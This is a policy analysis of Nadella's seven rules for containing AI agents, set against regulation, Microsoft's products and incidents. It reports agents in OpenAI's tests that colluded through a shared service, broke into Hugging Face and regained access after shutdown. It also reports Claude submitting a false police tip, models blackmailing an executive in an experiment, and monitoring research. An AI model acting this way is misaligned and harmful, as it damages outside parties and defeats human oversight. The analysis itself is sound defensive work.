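| Nadella's rule | Closest earlier rule | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Zunger: several reviewers, human or AI, for key decisions | Before March 2026 | No |
| Observe everything | EU AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems must log events automatically | 2024 | Yes, but with a delayed start |
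| Verifiability | Zunger: tests that include confused users and attackers | Before March 2026 | No |
| Independent controls | NIST: the least access needed, with a check on each request | 2020 | Only for US federal agencies |
| Independent auditability | US bank regulators: people who neither build nor use a model should validate it | 2011 | Guidance for banks |
| Containment | EU AI Act, Article 14: people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system | 2024 | Yes, but with a delayed start |
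| Incident disclosure | EU data protection law: companies must tell people about serious breaches of their data | 2018 | Yes |

The binding rules cover only narrow cases, and the broader rules are mostly voluntary. If the medical supplies wholesaler's agent leaked patients' records in Europe, the wholesaler might have to tell the patients. But nothing in the table requires the wholesaler to build a brake into the agent, or to tell other firms that the agent ordered the wrong gloves.

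### Zero trust

Companies used to check people mainly when they entered a network. Anyone inside could move around fairly freely, so an attacker with one stolen password could reach a great deal. Under zero trust, a company assumes that an attacker is already inside. It gives each person, device and program only the access needed for the task, checks each request when it arrives and keeps monitoring afterwards. Requests for data go through a separate policy system.

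Nadella's rules on access, records and containment follow this closely. NIST also mentioned AI agents in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It warned, in a short passage on agents that help run a network's security, that an attacker might trick one into doing something the attacker had no right to do. This is one of the dangers behind Nadella's advice on compromised models.

NIST's document is guidance that private companies can choose whether to follow. The White House made zero trust compulsory for federal agencies in 2022 and gave them until the end of September 2024 to meet its targets.

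Zero trust mostly controls who can do what, so it offers less protection against a bad decision by an authorized user. The wholesaler's agent has a valid account and permission to order syringes, so an order for a million could go through unless somebody had set a limit or the policy system flagged it as unusual. Nadella's rules on model diversity and records deal with this problem better than zero trust does.

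### The EU's stop button

The closest match for the emergency brake is Article 14 of the AI Act. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use, and can intervene or interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 is stricter than Nadella's proposal in one respect, because it requires the system to halt in a safe state. He asked only that someone be able to pause or shut down the model. If a manager stops the wholesaler's agent after it has paid a manufacturer but before it has confirmed the order, the wholesaler has paid for gloves it won't receive. A brake that met the EU's requirement would have to deal with the unfinished order.

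But Article 14 covers far fewer systems. "High-risk" is a legal category, and it mainly covers AI for certain uses in these areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- policing, migration and border control
- courts and elections

It also covers AI used as a safety component in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system in one of the listed areas can still be exempt if it does only a minor or preparatory task. An agent that orders gloves is not in a listed area, but if the wholesaler used the same model to rank job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply.

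The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, ten weeks before Nadella's essay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, Nadella was asking companies to do voluntarily for every model what the EU would not require until almost fourteen months later, and then only for some systems.

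The Act also splits responsibility between the supplier, which has to build in the means of oversight, and the company using the system, which has to assign competent people to carry it out. Nadella put nearly all the responsibility on the company using the model. A customer can't easily add a safe stopping point to a product that lacks one, so the EU's division is more realistic.

### Microsoft's earlier advice

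In March, Microsoft told security chiefs to give every agent its own identity and only the access its job required. It also recommended "least agency", which means giving an agent only the tools it needs. It said that ordinary software that follows fixed rules, never AI, should decide who gets access to what. Microsoft had thus published Nadella's main technical point, that the controls must sit outside the model, seven months before he did.

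Zunger had already covered other parts of Nadella's essay. He advised companies to send a random sample of decisions to several reviewers, human or AI, and to pass disagreements and high-impact cases to more experienced people. At the wholesaler, two reviewers might check one order in fifty, while any order for 4,000 boxes would go straight to a senior buyer. Nadella's rule is slightly stricter because it bars a model from verifying its own work. Under Zunger's advice, two copies of the same model could count as two reviewers, and both could make the same mistake.

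Even the comparison of AI to staff was not new at Microsoft. Zunger told companies to imagine AI as an enthusiastic new graduate who is "occasionally dumb as a rock", and Microsoft's March advice compared it to a very junior person.

However, a junior employee and an insider risk call for different kinds of caution. A manager checks a new graduate's work because beginners make mistakes, and checks less of it as the graduate improves. A security team guarding against insiders also watches experienced employees, even those with perfect records, because someone may have taken over their accounts.

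Microsoft was also much more relaxed in March. It told customers to make sure that a model came from a reputable source and mentioned the security checks it runs on the models it hosts. After listing several of AI's weaknesses, it asked whether they were a reason for concern and answered, "We don't think so." Nadella's October rules resemble the March advice, but he told the same customers to assume that every model was compromised, whoever had made it.

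The brake was also missing from both earlier pieces. Microsoft and Zunger wanted people to step in at chosen moments, such as before a large payment. That works when a company can predict where trouble will occur. A brake is for trouble it didn't predict, such as an agent that has sent sixty bad orders, each too small to need approval.

### Where the precedents are weaker

#### Presuming that the model is compromised

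This was new for Microsoft but not for people who study AI safety. In December 2023, Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, published a study of what it called AI control. The researchers gave GPT-4 programming tasks and tested which safeguards would catch flaws in its code if it was trying to hide them. A weaker model that they trusted looked for suspicious programs, and people had time to check only a few.

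Others had already compared AI models to insiders. In June 2025, Anthropic described models as potential "insider threats" after an experiment set in a fictional company. In the experiment, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them.

*Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, a June 2026 memo from Apollo Research, is even closer to Nadella's essay and has almost the same title. Apollo argued that the risk from a misaligned model in a government agency could be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. It found that existing insider-risk programmes had not adapted to AI. Apollo wanted the US government to test models before and during use and to monitor them, four months before Nadella advised companies to do the same.

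Nadella gave a new reason for an existing precaution. Redwood and Apollo were mainly worried about models with aims of their own, while he cited mistakes and attackers, which any security department already worries about. A manager who thinks scheming machines are science fiction can still accept his argument, which makes the precaution easier to win support for and easier to sell commercially.

#### Separating the supply of intelligence from authority over it

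This line has a commercial meaning and an older technical one, the 1970s security principle that Nadella cited. That principle probably comes from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force.

Businesses had applied the same idea to people for even longer. Neely pointed out that ability and authority are separate, so a bank doesn't give an analyst signing rights over its treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant.

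In commercial terms, one company can supply a model and another can decide what the model may do. This meaning is less familiar in security writing. If the developer released an update that let the agent negotiate prices by itself, Nadella's rule would let the wholesaler keep that ability switched off for as long as it liked. But Nadella had been arguing since July that customers should own the software around a model, so by October only his security reasons for the demand were new.

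#### Sharing failures across the industry

The incident disclosure rule is arguably the newest part of the proposal. Existing laws mostly require companies to report to a regulator or to the people harmed. Since August 2025, for example, the EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. That requirement would not cover the wholesaler, which is not a developer, and a competitor would learn nothing from a report that stayed with the regulator.

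Other fields have closer models. American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA since 1976, and banks have shared information about cyberattacks since the late 1990s. In AI, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped found, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though that arrangement is between developers.

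Nadella would extend the practice to the thousands of companies that use models but don't develop them. The technical details he asks for would matter, because other companies could do little with a report that "an agent placed duplicate orders." If the wholesaler explained that its agent repeated an order whenever the warehouse system took more than a minute to reply, they could quickly check for the same fault.

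The call for companies to report failures remains a good intention without an organisation to receive the reports or any protection for a company that admits a failure. Microsoft was well placed to start the reporting, since it runs agents itself and has customers in every industry. Nadella could have included one of Microsoft's failures in the essay.

### What Microsoft did after the essay

Nadella's proposal would have had more substance if Microsoft had bound itself to the rules, set a date for meeting them, published a technical standard or changed its products. A binding commitment would matter most because customers could hold Microsoft to it, whereas the company can reverse a product change or charge more for it. In the eight weeks after the essay, Microsoft mainly changed its products.

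#### The controls of 19 October

Nine days after the essay, Microsoft announced the first changes. Nadim Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced new ways to contain agents in Microsoft 365 E7, the company's top office subscription, and in Project Perception, its security system. Such controls take longer than nine days to build, so Microsoft had probably been working on them for some time before the essay. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, presented the essay as the thinking behind them.

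The system gives each agent a risk score and updates it continuously. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or the company intended, and the agent loses access as its score rises. If the wholesaler's agent began changing delivery addresses for no clear reason, it might first lose the ability to alter anything but still be able to look up stock. Larger actions could then require a person's approval. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops the agent.

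That last step is an emergency brake, so Microsoft's customers can expect to buy something close to what Nadella described. His brake needs a person to pull it, while Microsoft's system can also stop an agent automatically when the score is high enough. This is sensible, because an agent may send two hundred orders before a shift manager has finished reading the first alert. But the automatic brake depends on an accurate score, and judging what a company "intended" is much harder than counting orders.

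A score that starts low and rises also fits poorly with the advice to assume from the beginning that a model is compromised. Another of the new features, which Microsoft calls Dynamic Permissions, fits that advice better. An agent receives only the access a single task requires and loses it when the task ends. It can never have more authority than the person it works for. The wholesaler's agent could not pay an invoice the buyer using it was not allowed to pay, however low its risk score.

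Microsoft also announced Guardian Agents, which investigate when another agent's score changes and can contain that agent without waiting for a person. Riley noted that people still control the policies and approval rules. The design nevertheless comes close to what Nadella had warned about, in which one opaque model monitors another.

#### Availability and price

Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) found no release date in Microsoft's posts for the score, the shrinking access, the temporary permissions or the Guardian Agents. It cited a GeekWire report that the controls were in private preview, open only to selected customers, and that Microsoft planned to widen access at its Ignite conference in November. Microsoft's detection software, also part of the announcement, could already find 60 kinds of agent on employees' Windows computers, up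 from 25, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

E7 costs $99 per user per month, so a wholesaler with 40 employees would pay $3,960 a month to cover them all. Digital Matters said the new controls could also be bought as separate add-ons, but still expected most small charities to go without them in 2026. Those charities could still use Microsoft's basic register of agents, which comes with its ordinary business subscriptions. So Microsoft had built much of what Nadella recommended but had not made it the default for everyone.

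#### Ignite and the weeks around it

In early November, Microsoft used the insider comparison in Purview, its data-protection software. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) reported that the month's updates treated AI agents as insider risks and extended Purview's protection against data leaks to Copilot Cowork.

Ignite opened on 17 November. In a post about Agent 365, its service for managing agents, Microsoft (2026) announced that the risk score was moving to preview. Customers had registered more than 50 million agents with the service since its launch in May. Microsoft also described controls that restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access. This is useful because a manager will hesitate to stop an agent if doing so also locks the employee out of a system such as ordering.

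The post's only firm date was December, when Microsoft expected to finish giving agents from other companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, their own identities in its access system. A customer could then revoke a Claude agent's access in the same place as an employee's. This puts Nadella's separation of supply and authority into practice, though he had not mentioned that a competitor would supply the intelligence while the customer exercised its authority through Microsoft's software.

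Safety was only part of the event. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) listed new controls on agents' identity and governance beside controls on their cost, and reported that Microsoft was presenting its Copilot assistant as the operating system for work. In its own summary, Microsoft (2026) quoted Nadella naming trust as one of three aims and introduced Autopilot, an agent that handles recurring tasks and moves projects forward without a prompt at every step. Microsoft was giving agents more to do on their own while improving the means of stopping them. This is consistent with the essay but makes the brake more necessary.

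#### Commitments and standards

The highlights that Microsoft listed for Agent 365 at Ignite included neither a binding promise nor a shared technical standard. Microsoft may have made a smaller commitment elsewhere, but a pledge to run all its own agents under the seven rules would have been major news, and Nadella would have had strong reason to announce it on stage.

Of the two, the containment standard Nadella asked for matters more to customers. With such a standard, the wholesaler could buy its agent from one company and its brake from another, and an outside auditor could test whether the brake worked. Microsoft's identities for other companies' agents offer some of that convenience, but only to customers who manage their agents through Microsoft.

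## Whether the proposed rules fit the incidents

A dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung said the AI hacking happened "in Tests". Developers run most of those tests, often on models that customers can't buy yet. But a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle made clear that Nadella addressed his rules to the customers. Much of the coverage still implied that his emergency brake was a response to the hacking. IANS came closest to saying so outright, in a report published on Prokerala that went from the incidents to the need for an "effective AI kill switch".

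The emergency brake could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had two weeks' warning, but it could not have prevented the false police tip. In both cases, limits on what the models could access and do would probably have been better protection.

### Where the incidents happened

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic traced all four Claude break-ins to hacking tests. None of the break-ins behind the coverage came from an ordinary deployer, such as the medical supplies wholesaler.

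The proposed rules come closer to fitting a few of the incidents. Some that Anthropic disclosed in October arose from its internal use of Claude, where it was both developer and deployer. The UK AI Security Institute was using other organisations' models, which technically makes it a deployer, though its work is testing. OpenAI's system may have uploaded users' images from a product that people were using, but that remains unclear.

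The victims were often the kind of organisation Nadella was writing for. His rules would not have protected them, because the rules cover only the models a company runs itself. Hugging Face could have followed all seven rules and still lost data to OpenAI's agents.

The right safeguard also depends on the setting. The wholesaler can't cut its agent off from the internet, because the agent has to write to manufacturers. But the agent doesn't need to attack anything to do its job, so the wholesaler can allow a short list of actions and block the rest. A deployer like this depends mostly on permissions. A developer testing a model's hacking ability wants the model to try every attack it can, so it depends mostly on isolating the test, which it can usually run without the live internet.

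### The seven rules and the two cases

The table separates the two halves of Nadella's containment rule, because they lead to different answers.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Might have prevented it | Might have prevented it |
| Observe everything | Could have shortened it | Helped only afterwards |
| Verifiability | Might have prevented it | Might have prevented it |
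| Independent controls | Could have prevented it | Could have prevented it |
| Independent auditability | Helped only afterwards | Little bearing |
| Containment: limits from the start | Could have prevented it | Could have prevented it |
| Containment: the brake | Could have prevented it, and later shortened it | No use |
| Incident disclosure | Helped only afterwards | Helped only afterwards |

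### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had tried to contain its agents by giving them no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal software-download service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the agents shared one login for this service. Nadella's list of established security practices begins with establishing identity and limiting privileges, and a shared login does neither. The login also let the agents write to the service, so at first they could leave one another messages without hacking it.

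Separate logins without write permission might have prevented this cooperation, but they might not have stopped the break-in. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, and by 8 July the agents had got back online through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI concluded that it needed several independent barriers, so that agents would have to get past all of them.

A second model might also have helped. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they run, but OpenAI did not use it in the hacking tests. When OpenAI later tried the reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This supports Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work, although OpenAI was judging its own product with hindsight.

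#### The brake that OpenAI did not pull

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision from OpenAI's long account. Two weeks after the alert, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

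OpenAI paused its hacking tests when the service failed in early July but resumed them within days. At that point, the managers in charge still did not know that the agents were working together.

People noticed the activity and had days to act but misjudged it, so speed was not the main problem. Nadella requires that an authorised person be able to stop a model, but he does not discuss when that person should do so. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule fills that gap by making doubt a reason to stop.

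A brake could only have shortened the break-in once it had begun. The agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers, which was long enough for a person to step in. But OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in these tests, and the alert that exposed them came on 19 July, eight days after they got in.

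Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI began halting the test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of research models, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. Nadella pictured one person stopping one model, but a company with many agents first has to know which of them are running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt agents by type.

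Stopping an agent also leaves its work in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service.

#### What helped afterwards

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server.

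The two companies could make this connection because both had kept records and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack quickly. That is a good argument for Nadella's last rule, though the victim made the first disclosure and the company whose agents were responsible learned from it.

### The false police tip

Claude sent its tip at about 11:30 on a Saturday night, according to Novaknown. The harmful act was submitting a single form. To prevent it, a supervisor with a brake would have had to be watching at that hour and stop Claude before it submitted the form. Afterwards, she could have stopped Claude from moving on to the next web page, but she could not have recalled the tip.

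Software outside the model that let Claude fill in any form but blocked the final click would have prevented the false tip. This would probably have worked better than a clearer instruction, which still relies on the model to stop. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

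Nadella's verifiability rule suggests trying the set-up on invented pages first. That might also have revealed the problem, if someone had thought to include a form with serious consequences. A second model is a less certain safeguard, because it would have had to recognise a made-up witness statement as destructive, and another copy of Claude could easily have made the same mistake.

The records worked, but slowly. A log that nobody reads for ten weeks helps to explain an incident and does little to limit it.

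Disclosure could have mattered more than it did. Bot Mutiny reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable", but the delay did no obvious damage because the tip had gone to spam. If the tip had reached a detective, she might have spent weeks looking for the supposed witness, and perhaps only a call from Anthropic would have ended the search.

### Whether a person can stop an agent in time

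A brake that a person has to operate can be applied too late to prevent harm. In an invented example, the wholesaler's agent mistakenly starts emailing patients' records to the wrong hospitals. At 20 emails a minute, it reaches all 40 hospitals in two minutes. The shift manager receives an alert after ten minutes and stops the agent at once, but all the emails have already been sent.

If the wholesaler had limited the agent to one outside email a minute, only ten emails would have gone out by the time the alert arrived, and the manager could have prevented the other thirty. The brake is the same in both versions, but the limit would have given her time to use it. With a complete log, she would also have known which ten hospitals to call.

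OpenAI's new timetable is slower than the manager's. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up a concern, and for the most severe alerts staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A response within an hour would have been quick enough to matter during the 13-hour advance through Hugging Face's servers, but it would have made no difference to the police tip. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

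The other cases in which someone used a brake show a similar delay. The UK AI Security Institute shut down every run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but by then its agents had been targeting outsiders for three days. Axios reported in July that the OpenAI model that left its test environment had already posted on GitHub when the company paused it. Monitoring also misses some harmful behaviour altogether, and operators then have no reason to use a brake.

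Specialists also doubted that human reactions could be relied on. Antipov warned on 12 October that people who supervise fast-moving agents soon stop paying attention and approve requests automatically. A week later, Abdo announced Microsoft's new controls and wrote in the title that security "must move at their speed". Microsoft was selling the faster controls, so it had a reason to stress speed. The inattention Antipov described is harder to solve with a product, because a faster alert does not help a supervisor who has stopped reading alerts.

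### The defence of Nadella's rules

Nadella could fairly reply that the brake is half of one of the seven proposed rules, all of which Constantin listed, and that many headline writers emphasized it. He wanted "contained systems whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test", and he wanted companies to set those limits before anything went wrong. By November he was talking in Sydney about surrounding models with capable layers, which has more to do with limits than with a brake.

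He could add that the same limits work inside a developer's tests. Controls outside the model, which 정 stressed to Korean readers, matter as much in a laboratory as in a warehouse. After July, OpenAI began putting two independent layers of network controls around its high-risk tests and preventing the software inside from altering its own limits. It also planned to have its models regularly attack the test environments to find weaknesses, which is close to what Nadella calls verifiability. OpenAI announced these measures six weeks before his essay, having reached much the same conclusions because of the incident.

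This defends the essay well but does little to support the claim that a brake addresses the hacking. Even the full set of rules is harder to apply in a hacking test than in a business. The wholesaler can refuse to give its agent hacking tasks or the tools for them, but a developer that wants to measure the most a model can do has to remove some restrictions that a customer would keep. The outer limits then have to hold against a model that the developer has asked to find security flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several in the service that was supposed to keep them offline.
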